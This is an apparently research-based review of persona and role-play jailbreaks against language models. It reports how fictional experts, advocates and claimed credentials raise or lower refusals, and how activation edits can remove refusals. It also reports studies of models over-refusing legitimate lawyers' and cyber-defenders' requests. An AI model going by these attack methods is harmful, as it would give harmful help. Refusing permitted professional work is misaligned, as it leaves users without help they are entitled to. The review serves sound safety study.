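The jailbreak tax has fallen as models have improved. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, used harmless science questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones. They tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best result, as a persistent attacker would.

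They express the tax as the share of normal accuracy that a jailbreak removes:

relative loss = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak ÷ accuracy without it)

On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, Haiku 4.5 scored 64.6% normally and an average of 39.1% when jailbroken, a relative loss of about 39%. Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost only about 6%.

| Test | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
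|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| WMDP Bio (mostly recall of biology) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| CloningScenarios (multi-step DNA cloning) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

Across the five tests, the average relative loss was 33.1% for Haiku and 7.7% for Opus at maximum effort. Most of Opus's remaining loss came from the cloning problems.

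These averages mainly describe coded requests, since 19 of the 28 jailbreaks hide the question in a cipher. AIM isn't in the set. Role-play and similar attacks had an even lower tax, which dropped steeply between Haiku 4.5 and the next model up, Sonnet 4, and stayed in single digits for all the stronger models. By the same formula, GPT-3.5 lost about 23% of its accuracy under Evil Confidant on the tasks that Salinas and Morstatter used. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but a capable enough model can apparently play a part and still answer correctly.

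The loss may be larger in long tasks. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues used nine of the jailbreaks on a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training while it did open-ended biology research with software tools. On average, it lost 40% of its normal score. The researchers had adapted the attacks from ones designed for single questions, and they expect that a skilled attacker could do better.

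The study measured what a model can still do once a jailbreak has succeeded, so a low tax doesn't mean that these jailbreaks work. Most of the 28 don't get past the separate filters that Anthropic runs on its strongest models. But developers can no longer assume that a jailbroken model will be too impaired to help. Zhu and colleagues recommend leaving that assumption out of safety cases, the documents in which a developer argues that a model is safe enough to release.

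## Fictional experts and advocates written for one subject

### What an invented expert adds

A fictional expert is an invented person who claims to know a particular field and has a reason, within the story, to share that knowledge. DAN and AIM, by contrast, take questions on any subject. A fictional advocate is also written for one subject, but has strong views on it and wants to persuade others. An advocate needs no special knowledge. Much of the evidence about these characters concerns advocates more than experts.

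A fictional expert has a backstory and motives, which DAN lacks. The backstory explains how the expert knows the answer, and the motives explain why they would share it with whoever is asking. The user therefore doesn't need to tell the model that its rules no longer apply.

The character's profession also implies a style of writing. Specialists write for each other in detail and in technical terms, usually without adding warnings. If the persona account of pretraining is right, a model that has taken on a specialist's voice is likely to continue with a full answer, because a refusal would be out of character.

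Fictional experts and advocates also change what the user has to ask. They already have a subject and a purpose, so the question can be one that would seem ordinary in another conversation, whereas DAN has no subject and its user still has to ask for the forbidden material outright. For example, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, asked models about the roles of men and women in society. A chatbot can answer that harmlessly as itself, but a bigoted character will give a bigoted answer.

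Filtering out DAN's open claims about rules, or training a model to ignore them, would probably not stop a prompt that uses a fictional expert or advocate. Checking the question alone doesn't help much either, because the harmful meaning comes from the question and the character together. A filter for sinister characters would also block ordinary fiction.

These are inferences from how the prompts work, not test results. Shah and colleagues didn't use the optional moderation tools that companies offered, so their success rates don't show what a filter would have caught.

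### Success rates in 2023 and 2026

Shah and colleagues matched characters to 43 kinds of content that AI companies prohibited. Prompts using these characters raised GPT-4's rate of harmful answers from 0.23% to 42.5%. The same prompts raised the rate from 1.4% to 61.0% on Claude 2 and from 0.23% to 35.9% on Vicuna, an open model.

Claude's result is surprising because earlier in 2023, Claude v1.3 had refused every harmful request that Wei and colleagues made through AIM or Evil Confidant. Anthropic's training against evil characters may not have covered characters written for one subject. But the two studies also used different versions of Claude and different questions, which could explain the different results.

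The judge in this study was GPT-4, which decided whether each answer contained any harmful content related to its category. The researchers checked it against 300 answers that they had labelled by hand. Of the answers it flagged, 91% were harmful, but it missed about a third of the harmful ones. The published rates are therefore probably too low. If the same error rates held throughout, a rough correction would be:

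corrected rate = reported rate × 0.91 ÷ 0.66

This would raise GPT-4's 42.5% to about 59%.

All three models are now obsolete. The best recent evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who in January 2026 tried characters from Shah's collection on Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, open models released in 2024 and 2025. They sampled 1,100 character-question pairs, covering 44 kinds of harm by their count, and put the character in the system prompt.

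Before the researchers adjusted the models' internal activity, the models gave harmful answers in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases with a character, against 0.5% to 4.5% with the question alone. A language model again judged the answers, but it agreed with a human evaluator too often for its errors to explain such a large gap.

So characters from a 2023 study still worked on models released one or two years later. By contrast, the popular DAN-era prompts had mostly stopped working on GPT-3.5 within a year, though DAN still succeeded about 40% of the time on the open models Krishna and colleagues tested. Lu's three models are well behind the best models of 2026, and Lu's results don't show how a closed service with its own filters would respond.

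The low rates of harmful answers without a character often reflect harmless questions, whereas in most jailbreak tests a low baseline means that the model refuses. Shah and colleagues asked each of their 43 questions 20 times without a character, and GPT-4's 0.23% amounts to two harmful answers out of 860. But their question for the category "advocating for genocide" was about population control methods, which they admit isn't strictly related to genocide. One of Lu's questions was about succeeding at a ransomware attack, but another was about reducing a company's overhead costs, and answering that one with ordinary business advice doesn't show that a model resists harmful requests.

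The jump from 0.23% to 42.5% therefore has two causes. Sometimes the character gets the model to answer a question it would have refused, and sometimes it gives a harmful meaning to an otherwise harmless question. Both lead to harmful answers, but only the first is a failure of refusal in the usual sense.

### Opinions and know-how

Shah's results suggest that expertise is not what makes these characters effective. If it were, they should do best on requests that require it, but the pattern is nearly the opposite. The table shows the share of answers that the judge marked as harmful in nine of the 43 categories.

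| Category | Claude 2 | GPT-4 | Vicuna | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting xenophobia | 100.0% | 97.8% | 91.1% | 96.3% |
| Supporting child labour | 95.6% | 91.1% | 71.1% | 85.9% |
| Promoting disinformation campaigns | 86.7% | 77.8% | 84.4% | 83.0% |
| Promoting sexism | 100.0% | 82.2% | 60.0% | 80.7% |
| Encouraging tax evasion | 53.3% | 77.8% | 71.1% | 67.4% |
| Advocating for genocide | 66.7% | 2.2% | 15.6% | 28.1% |
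| Promoting deepfakes | 48.9% | 28.9% | 6.7% | 28.1% |
| Encouraging illegal hacking | 48.9% | 13.3% | 6.7% | 23.0% |
| Spreading computer malware | 8.9% | 13.3% | 8.9% | 10.4% |

A model can write something xenophobic or sexist without restricted knowledge, because it only has to express a point of view, which an advocate provides. The seven categories that concern prejudice against a group averaged 74.2%, while hacking, malware and deepfakes, which depend most clearly on technical skill, averaged 20.5%.

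The pattern has exceptions. The rate was fairly high for tax evasion, which takes some knowledge, while GPT-4 almost never advocated for genocide, which takes none. Developers may have trained their models harder against the gravest subjects, whether or not an answer requires expertise.

The success rates for each category are also much less reliable than they look, because each model's 45 answers in a category were all to the same question. GPT-4 wrote these questions, and its own safeguards kept it from writing very explicit ones. This probably affected the technical categories most, since it's harder to ask vaguely for technical instructions than for an opinion. The category names can also mislead. The question for "supporting terrorist activities" was about the impact of extreme beliefs on society, so the 30.4% success rate there is weak evidence of how often the models would give practical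 help with terrorism.

The judge also did not distinguish opinions from instructions. An answer praising hackers could count as harmful content about hacking, just as a working method would. Even the low rates for technical subjects may therefore include answers with no technical value.

Lu and colleagues used a more demanding judge, which chose among nine labels. These distinguish between answers that are related but uninformative, answers that lack a few key elements, and answers that a person could easily use. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) similarly counts an answer as harmful only if it gives concrete assistance with a harmful aim. But the 65.3% to 88.5% range combines all 44 kinds of harm, so it doesn't show whether the models gave usable technical help as often as they expressed harmful opinions. The shortened technical answers printed in the paper mainly name well-known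 methods of deception and concealment, which someone would still have to learn how to carry out.

Shah and colleagues printed redacted examples in which GPT-4, in character, gave instructions for making an illegal drug and a bomb. These came from a version of the attack in which a person refined the prompts and continued the conversation. Because they are individual examples, they don't show how often GPT-4 would produce such text or whether the instructions were correct.

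Another experiment by Lu and colleagues suggests that assigning a model a profession does very little by itself to make it answer harmful questions. They asked a model to play one of 275 roles and answer an unrelated question, then asked it a harmful question from Shah's collection. When the model played a researcher or a lawyer, its internal activity was close to its normal activity as the Assistant, and it very rarely gave harmful answers when its activity was in that range.

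The character's motives may therefore matter more than their expertise, but the experiment didn't compare the same expert with and without a reason to share dangerous knowledge, so it can't separate the two. Shah and colleagues also reported that their attack's success depended strongly on the choice of persona.

### Whether the technical answers are useful

A character has to do two things to provide useful technical help. It has to get the model to answer, and the answer has to be correct:

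chance of correct help = chance of an answer × chance that an answer is correct

A character that gets a model to answer 80% of questions, with half the answers correct, provides correct help 40% of the time. A character that gets the model to answer only 50%, with 90% of the answers correct, provides correct help 45% of the time. Nikolić and colleagues measure accuracy only on questions where the jailbreak worked, because otherwise a weak jailbreak could look the same as one that makes the model less accurate.

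Removing refusals doesn't necessarily produce harmful answers, let alone correct ones. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, found that optimised personas cut refusals by 50–70% across several models. But when GPT-4o's refusals on one set of requests fell from 99.2% to 0.8%, its harmful answers rose only from 3.7% to 4.4%.

The most relevant evidence on accuracy comes from a study of Claude models by Zhu and colleagues. It found that role-play and similar attacks had little effect on the accuracy of the stronger models. Seven of the 28 jailbreaks changed the model's persona, but all seven also used another technique, such as a cipher or text designed to override the model's instructions, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of playing an expert.

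The study does suggest that an elaborate character could make a model's answers less accurate, because a detailed life story adds text to the question. Among the nine jailbreaks that didn't use a cipher, those that added more text tended to reduce accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.72. But nine jailbreaks are a small sample, and the longer ones may also have been more confusing in other ways.

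After applying a jailbreak, Zhu and colleagues also asked the model to adopt the persona of an expert in the relevant field before reasoning about a question. This was one of ten ways they asked for answers, and none was the best choice for more than 20% of the jailbreaks. An expert persona therefore wasn't a dependable way to get more accurate answers.

Earlier work on harmless questions found a modest benefit. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator* (2024) gave models many personas and tested them on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions from school and university subjects. Personas with more education scored higher on average. Expert personas could help on questions in their own field while lowering overall performance. That drop would matter less to a jailbreaker, who needs the character to know only one subject.

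These findings make it plausible that a capable model could play an expert and still give correct answers, but they don't establish that it would do so on a restricted technical subject. A proper test would ask a model the same hard questions, with known answers, while it played an expert in the subject, a general character and no character. Researchers could first train the model to refuse questions about a harmless subject, as Nikolić and colleagues did, so that the test wouldn't require dangerous information.

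Attackers evidently consider expert characters useful for technical work. Google reported in May 2026 that hackers, including some linked to governments, often ask its Gemini model to act as a cybersecurity expert. One group used such characters to research software vulnerabilities.

This doesn't show that the characters changed Gemini's answers. flyingpenguin's *Mark of the Prompt*, a post on a security blog, objects that Google didn't show what Gemini would have refused without them. The criticism is fair, because much security research is legitimate and Gemini might have answered the same questions anyway. The hackers may also have used the expert role to try to get better answers, as many ordinary users do.

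Google says that these attempts often meet resistance. In The Hacker News' *Google Reports State-Backed Hackers Using Gemini AI for Recon and Attack Support* (2026), Steve Miller, who leads AI threat work at Google's threat intelligence group, said that attempts to bypass the safeguards "are not always successful". He added that Gemini was getting better at recognising persona-based tricks, though Google has an interest in saying so. Some of the hackers in the article claimed to be security researchers themselves, which is a claim about credentials rather than the use of a fictional character.

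## Whether claimed credentials lower refusals

### The model's expertise and the user's

A prompt can tell the model to play an expert ("You are a pharmacist") or claim that the user is one ("I am a pharmacist"). In the second case, the model still answers as the Assistant.

There is no reason to expect a user's claimed credential to have the same effect on refusals as a role assigned to the model. A role affects how the model answers but contains no information about who will read the answer, while a credential claim gives the model a reason to answer. A pharmacist who asks what dose of a drug is dangerous probably wants to prevent an overdose, and a human adviser would take that into account too.

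Even researchers can confuse a user's claim to have credentials with an instruction for the model to play a role. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts in which the user claims to be a lawyer, but the abstract of an earlier version, *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026), described these prompts as telling the model to act as a court's assistant.

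### Lawyers using small models

Lawyers with confidential files may prefer to run a small model on their own computers, and prompting guides often advise users to state their role. Kucherenko and colleagues tested whether stating a role changes how often a model refuses. They took 1,000 harmless requests that look harmful, about subjects such as violence and crime, from OR-Bench, a collection used to measure over-refusal. They sent each request to four small open models, first alone, then with a sentence claiming that the user was a defence lawyer or legal counsel for a national supreme court. For comparison, they tried a DAN-like declaration that the usual content restrictions didn't apply. The table shows the share of requests that each model refused in English.

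| Model | No prefix | Defence lawyer | Supreme-court counsel | Restrictions declared void |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% | 11.1% | 13.2% | 27.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10.7% | 15.2% | 21.8% | 9.3% |
| Apertus 8B | 5.6% | 14.3% | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.2% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 3.1% |

The legal credentials made Llama, Gemma and Apertus refuse 1.4 to 2.6 times as often. Gemma and Apertus refused more after a polite professional introduction than after an open attempt to cancel their rules. Qwen rarely refused. The researchers describe its changes as not statistically significant, although their table marks the small rise for the lawyer as barely significant.

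The abstract reports a much larger increase of 2 to 20 times, which fits the results for some individual languages and subjects better than the English totals. In French, the supreme-court claim raised Apertus's refusals from 1.4% to 25.1%. In German, it raised Apertus's refusals only from 1.9% to 3.5% but Llama's from 16.5% to 53.3%.

To check whether the exact wording was responsible, Kucherenko and colleagues rewrote both legal introductions at the same length and in the same style, and tested them on the requests about sex. Refusals stayed far above the normal level. The researchers concluded that the claim of authority itself causes the effect, but the check doesn't establish this, because every version still mentioned a legal job. Testing an introduction of similar length about something irrelevant, such as the user's hobbies, would show whether the models react to authority or to any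 introduction.

The introduction could also have looked like a pretext because the requests weren't written for lawyers, but a second experiment makes this explanation less likely. The researchers asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of real criminal judgments by the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, material that a court's lawyer would have. With the supreme-court claim, Llama's refusals in English rose from 18.8% to 69.0%. Apertus also refused more, mainly in French. Gemma's refusals had doubled on the OR-Bench requests, but here it refused almost nothing with or without the claim. The effect therefore depends on the task as well as on the model and the language.

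### Students defending a network

The same pattern appears in requests made for real work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the requests, although every request came from a legitimate defender.

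The models refused 21.8% of requests that contained a sign of authorisation, such as the name of the competition or the term "blue team" for the defending side, and 11.6% of requests that did not. Among requests with attack-related terms such as "exploit" or "payload", they refused 50.0% of those with a sign of authorisation and 28.7% of those without.

This association may have other causes. Students may have been more likely to mention the competition when they were asking for something that resembled an attack, in which case the task could have caused the refusal. The keyword search also counted phrases such as "our network", which are hardly credentials. The 50% figure rests on very few cases. Based on the published percentages, only about ten of the 2,390 requests contained both an offensive term and a sign of authorisation, and roughly five of those were refused.

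Campbell and colleagues tested the cause more directly by having a language model reword requests to remove the mention of authorisation while keeping the technical content. On the same tasks, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This suggests that mentioning authorisation itself raises refusals, though perhaps by less than the drop implies. Their description suggests that they reworded only requests a model had already refused. If so, the model would probably have answered some of them on a second try without any rewording.

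The absolute refusal rates are probably too high. A program identified refusals by searching for set phrases. One of these was "potentially malicious", which could also appear in a good answer about suspicious network traffic. In a sample of 200 answers, the program counted 50% as refusals, while human annotators counted 35%.

Campbell and colleagues offer two explanations, neither of which they tested. A justification may signal to the model that the request is sensitive. Or the model may have learned from jailbreaks that people who say they have permission are often lying. But unlike a DAN prompt, a job is something honest people have reasons to mention.

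Describing the user can also change what a question seems to be for. In *Who's Asking?* (2025), a model correctly answered a factual question about Parkinson's disease but refused it when the user was described as a retiree, because it took the question as a request for medical advice. Similarly, if a user claims to be a defence lawyer, a general question about crime might seem to be about a real case.

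### When the request is harmful

The legal and cybersecurity studies both used legitimate requests, so they measure over-refusal. A model that refuses honest lawyers more often might still be easier for a fake lawyer to fool. To test this, researchers would have to keep a harmful request the same and change only the claimed credential. The closest available experiments change some other detail about the user.

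In *Who's asking?*, a different paper with almost the same title, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) varied the user's character. They took 100 requests, about 90% of them harmful, and put around 100 first-person statements in front of each, describing traits such as curious, altruistic, law-abiding or selfish. Without any description, Llama 2 13B, now long out of date, responded to 39% of the requests. Most of the antisocial descriptions lowered that rate. Among the benevolent ones, only "curious" raised it significantly, while claims to be altruistic or law-abiding didn't reliably help. The researchers suspect that the model discounted users' praise of themselves.

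That scepticism may not be the whole explanation. The descriptions also tended to increase refusals of harmless requests, so the model may have been reacting partly to a hundred lines of unusual text. The measurements are rough too, because an automated judge counted any willingness to answer as a response, and the human raters who checked it agreed only moderately with each other.

*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) compared eight models' responses to pairs of requests for help with misconduct that differed only in whether the user gave a motive. Stating the motive raised refusals from 55% to 63% (the 95% confidence interval for the increase was 3.5 to 12.2 percentage points). Giving a reason can therefore make models more likely to refuse a request that was already improper. This doesn't settle what a credential would do, because a motive for misconduct may be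 incriminating in a way that a profession isn't.

These results give little support to the idea that false credentials reliably jailbreak models. A particular credential may still work on a particular model, such as a medical credential used with a question about drugs.

### A debate coach and a safety monitor

*DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) tested a role for the model and a claim about the user in the same experiment. Four recent models were asked to deflect 80 statements with a named fallacy, such as attacking the speaker instead of the argument. Some requests were plain, some gave the model the role of a debate coach helping students recognise manipulation, and some began with the user claiming to be running a political campaign. Another version included no role or claim about the user but let the model choose among three fallacies. The table shows how often the models refused.

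| Model | Plain request | Model is a debate coach | User runs a political campaign | Free choice of fallacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37.6% | 0.6% | 85.2% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32.8% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The coaching role almost eliminated refusals from Claude and GPT, while the claim about the user made refusals far more common. DeepSeek and Grok hardly ever refused, so their results don't show the effect of either.

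The claimed role does not explain all of this. Someone running a campaign presumably wants to use the fallacy on voters, and openly stating an intent to manipulate an opponent had a similar effect on both models. The coaching prompt also changed the task from deflecting a statement to writing an example for students. Depending on the model, between 89.2% and 99.1% of the answers named the fallacy alongside the example, which makes them more like teaching material than propaganda. Labelled fallacies are also much less harmful than instructions for a weapon.

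The last column is another reason for caution, because Claude and GPT almost stopped refusing there without playing any role, though Claude surrounded most of those answers with disclaimers. Kanke interprets the results as sensitivity to the whole structure of a request, not to the role in particular.

A role can also make a model refuse more. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, gave small open models a "safety monitor" persona, described as a specialist in spotting harmful requests. On the attacks in JailbreakBench, this raised refusals from 53.2% to 70.9%, apparently for Qwen 2.5 7B alone. A bare label of a few words produced about half the gain. (The paper's main proposal, PRISM, is a method for training a model to keep the benefits of such personas without needing the prompt.)

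The persona worked less well in a wider comparison. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate from 19.0% to 29.1% and left Mistral 7B's at 68.4%. Two reasoning models based on DeepSeek-R1 refused none of the attacks with or without it. Hu and colleagues argue that a persona can only strengthen behaviour that training has left in the model, and that these two lost their safety training when their developers retrained them on reasoning examples.

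The safety monitor's description told the model to keep firm boundaries against harmful content, so much of the effect may come from that instruction rather than the expertise. A coach and a monitor are both knowledgeable, but they have opposite attitudes to producing a bad example. Motive may matter more than profession, as it may with fictional experts. The score counts only refused attacks, so it doesn't measure how many harmless requests the monitor would have refused.

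Hu and colleagues found that expert roles matched to the subject lowered accuracy on MMLU from 71.6% to 68.0% with a short label and to 66.3% with a long description. Accuracy fell in all four groups of subjects. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator* had found that experts could help in their own fields, so the effect probably varies between models, and Hu and colleagues tested only small ones. For a jailbreaker using a small model, a detailed expert role could make the answer less reliable even when the role gets past a refusal.

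### Why a model can't check a credential

If a lawyer and someone pretending to be one make the same claim in otherwise identical conversations, the model can't tell them apart. At best, it can estimate how often people who make that claim are telling the truth.

Suppose that 1,000 people ask a sensitive question, and 900 have a good reason. If 10% of those 900 mention their profession, they make 90 honest claims. If half of the other 100 invent a profession, they make 50 false ones. People with bad reasons then make 36% of the claims (50 of 140), though they ask only 10% of the questions. With these invented numbers, a model could reasonably treat a claimed credential as a warning sign. A credential is reassuring only if people with good reasons mention their jobs at a higher rate than people with bad reasons lie about theirs. If credentials reliably lowered refusals, more people would have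 a reason to lie.

The harm an answer could do also matters. A developer can accept some false claims of credentials when the question is about safe drug doses, since most of that information is in any pharmacy leaflet. The same proportion of false claims would be unacceptable for a question about making a pathogen more dangerous.

A higher average refusal rate doesn't stop a persistent attacker, who can try one story after another. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used Claude against about 30 organisations after its operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it. In a shorter summary, Anthropic wrote instead that the operators had told Claude it was an employee of such a firm, which would assign a role to the model.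 The attackers also broke the work into small tasks that looked innocent, so the case doesn't show how much either story contributed.

### What verified access changes

With verified access, the company running the model confirms a person's identity, employer or authorisation outside the conversation and attaches a permission to their account. It then applies looser restrictions when that account asks about the relevant subject. An attacker who copies a lawyer's introduction doesn't get those looser restrictions without the lawyer's account. Campbell and colleagues point out that authorisation in real security work is already explicit, auditable and tied to a person's role, and argue that models should be able to take it into account.

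This only works if the permission reaches the model, or the filters around it, through a channel the user can't write to. The system prompt isn't necessarily such a channel, since anyone who builds an application on a model can usually write one, and Evil Confidant worked better on GPT-4 when it was placed in the system prompt.

Verification confirms who someone is, but not what they intend to do. A verified professional can misuse their access, and a thief can take over their account. The company can at least record what the account does and withdraw its permission, which it can't do when the credential is only a sentence in a prompt. Verification also disadvantages people who have legitimate needs but no institution to vouch for them. The students in the cyber defence competition were authorised to do everything they asked about, but some might have struggled to prove it to an AI company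 in the middle of an attack.

Verified access doesn't help with a model that runs on the user's own computer, because no company is involved to check credentials. The lawyers in Kucherenko's study would choose such a model to keep their files away from outside services. For them, the researchers recommend that institutions test whether a model reliably answers legitimate professional requests before adopting it. Those tests should include the introductions that staff actually use, since an introduction meant to help may trigger the refusal.

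## What role-play changes inside the model

When a model answers a harmful request in character, the answer alone doesn't show what went wrong. The role may have led the model to process the request as harmless, or the model may have detected the harm as usual and answered anyway. A developer would fix the first problem by improving how the model detects harm, and the second by making sure that detection leads to a refusal.

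Researchers look for the difference in a model's activations. A language model splits text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which produces a vector (a long list of numbers) for every token. These vectors are the activations, and they hold what the model has computed about the text so far. Anyone with a copy of the model can record them, or change them while the model runs to see whether the answer changes. This is why the experiments below all use open models, most of them small.

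### The harm signal at the request and at the answer

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* compares activations at the request with activations at the short marker that follows the user's message and opens the model's turn. This marker is the last text the model processes before it generates its answer. The "safety relay" is the supposed link between these two points. Information about harm at the request has to influence the start of the answer if it is to produce a refusal.

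The researchers took 920 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard collections, and wrote a harmless counterpart to each with the same topic, grammar and output format. They gave the requests to four models, first plainly and then inside four role-play framings. All four framings gave the model a security-related job, so they are closer to fictional experts than to DAN or AIM. The table shows how often the models refused the harmful requests, with the role-play figures averaged over the four framings.

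| Model | AdvBench, plain | AdvBench, role-play | HarmBench, plain | HarmBench, role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.9% | 5.9% | 54.2% | 10.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7% | 4.2% | 41.0% | 5.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96.5% | 5.7% | 49.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 99.4% | 0.0% | 69.8% | 0.0% |

Gemma's 52.7% is probably too low. For three of the models, including Gemma, a program identified refusals by searching for set phrases. In a separate run judged by a language model, Gemma refused 98.8% of 257 plain AdvBench requests.

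To measure the harm signal, the researchers averaged the activations for the harmful requests and subtracted the average for the harmless ones. They did this at both points, with and without role-play. Call the plain difference r and the difference under role-play δ. The score is how much of r survives in δ:

score = ⟨δ, r⟩ ÷ ⟨r, r⟩

The angle brackets mean an inner product, which is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in two vectors. If r is (4, 0) and δ is (1, 2), then ⟨δ, r⟩ is 4, ⟨r, r⟩ is 16 and the score is 0.25. The 2 in δ doesn't affect the score because the plain signal, r, is 0 in that direction. A score of 1 means the signal is as strong as it was without role-play, and 0 means none of it is left in its original direction.

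The next table gives the scores for three models, averaged over the last quarter of their layers. It covers only requests that a model refused when asked plainly.

| | At the request | At the start of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, role-play removed the refusal | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| AdvBench, the model still refused | 0.74–0.83 | 0.26–0.30 |
| HarmBench, role-play removed the refusal | 0.79–0.85 | 0.17–0.25 |
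| HarmBench, the model still refused | 0.76–0.85 | 0.35–0.40 |

Qwen 3 isn't in the table because it never refused under role-play, so there was no second group to compare. Its scores followed the same pattern where role-play stopped it from refusing.

While processing the request, the models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones about as well when they later complied as when they refused. At the start of the answer, role-play weakened the signal that distinguishes the two kinds of request in both cases, but more when the model complied. Most of the loss was in the signal's size, though its direction changed too.

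Part of this pattern arises because these models process text from left to right. Text after a request can't change the activations at the request, only those at later points, such as the start of the answer. The part of each framing that came after the request therefore couldn't affect the first measurement. The score also measures an average difference along one direction, so a low score at the start of the answer doesn't prove that information about harm is gone. The model could represent it in another form.

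The researchers also caution that only their plain requests, not their role-play prompts, came with a system message telling the model that it was a helpful assistant. For Llama and the two Qwen models, the comparison of refusal rates therefore mixes the effect of role-play with the effect of removing that message. Gemma doesn't accept system messages, so its prompts differed only in the role-play. It showed the same pattern, with AdvBench scores of 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the start of the answer when it complied, against 0.26 at the start of the answer when it refused. In another experiment, the researchers treated the system message the same way throughout, and the average refusal rate across three models still fell from 78.0% to 4.4%. The missing message can't explain most of the lost refusals, but nobody has repeated the internal measurements on Llama and Qwen with the system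 message held constant.

### Putting the refusal back

To test whether the weak signal causes lost refusals or only accompanies them, the researchers edited the activations at the start of the answer without changing the prompt.

The researchers added back the part of the harm signal that role-play had removed (r − δ), an edit they call repair. With the best settings, the model refused up to 100% of the requests it had answered under role-play. They also did the opposite, removing the harm signal on plain requests that the model would normally refuse. With the strongest settings, the model stopped refusing up to 96.8% of those requests. The model's internal state just before it writes can therefore determine whether it refuses.

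These results are best cases, because the researchers tried many layers and strengths and tested each edit on the same requests they had used to build it. The effect of repair also varied widely with the framing. On AdvBench, it raised Qwen 3's refusals by 99.2 percentage points under one framing and by only 0.2 points under another.

A more careful test looked for the parts of Llama responsible for the effect. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens. Using one set of requests, the researchers picked three heads in a single layer that seemed to respond to the fictional scenario. They then ran 258 other requests, keeping the scenario in the prompt but replacing those heads' outputs with those from runs without it. Harmful answers fell by 56.2 points (95% confidence interval 49.6 to 62.6).

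The evidence doesn't establish that these heads turn role-play on. When the researchers put the heads' scenario outputs into a prompt that had no scenario, harmful answers rose by only 20.5 points. They also tested whether the heads distinguish acting something out from analysing it, and the results changed with the wording of the instruction. It remains unclear whether the heads work through the harm signal at all. The test wasn't fully independent, because 230 of the 258 requests had already appeared in earlier stages of the project.

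Such edits can't be used as a defence either, because they made Llama and Gemma refuse more requests of every kind. When the researchers shifted the activations to cancel the average effect of the scenario, refusals of harmless requests rose by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma.

### How much the persona contributes

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* also separates the character from the rest of the prompt, which the 2023 experiments on AIM did not fully do. The researchers divided each framing into the persona, the scenario, and the instructions about the task and the form of the answer, then tested every combination with the same system message. The table shows averages across Llama, Gemma and Qwen 2.5. The two columns don't add up to 100% because some answers were neither refusals nor harmful.

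| Parts of the framing | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

The persona alone raised harmful answers by less than 4 points, but it raised them by about 14 points when added to a prompt that already had the other two parts. Each part's effect depended on what else was in the prompt, so no single figure measures how much a character matters. All four personas were professionals, though, and a villain might have had a larger effect.

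The persona with the scenario drew almost exactly as many refusals as the scenario with the instructions, but its rate of harmful answers was 15 points lower, so refusals and harmful answers again did not change together.

The persona's effect is the least certain of these results. With Qwen 3 included, it comes to 12.4 points when the other two parts are present. But the judge marked about 16% of its verdicts in this experiment as uncertain, most of them verdicts of harm, and no independent people checked a representative sample. When the researchers assumed that every ambiguous verdict was wrong in the least favourable way, the persona's effect could lie anywhere from a fall of 26.5 points to a rise of 46.3. Under the same assumption, the scenario still added at least 9.9 points when the instructions were present, and the instructions added at least 17.9 points when the scenario was present.

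### The Assistant Axis

The harm signal concerns what the user is asking for, whereas Lu and colleagues studied which character the model answers as. They asked whether a model's activations place its characters in a recognisable order, and where the default Assistant falls in it.

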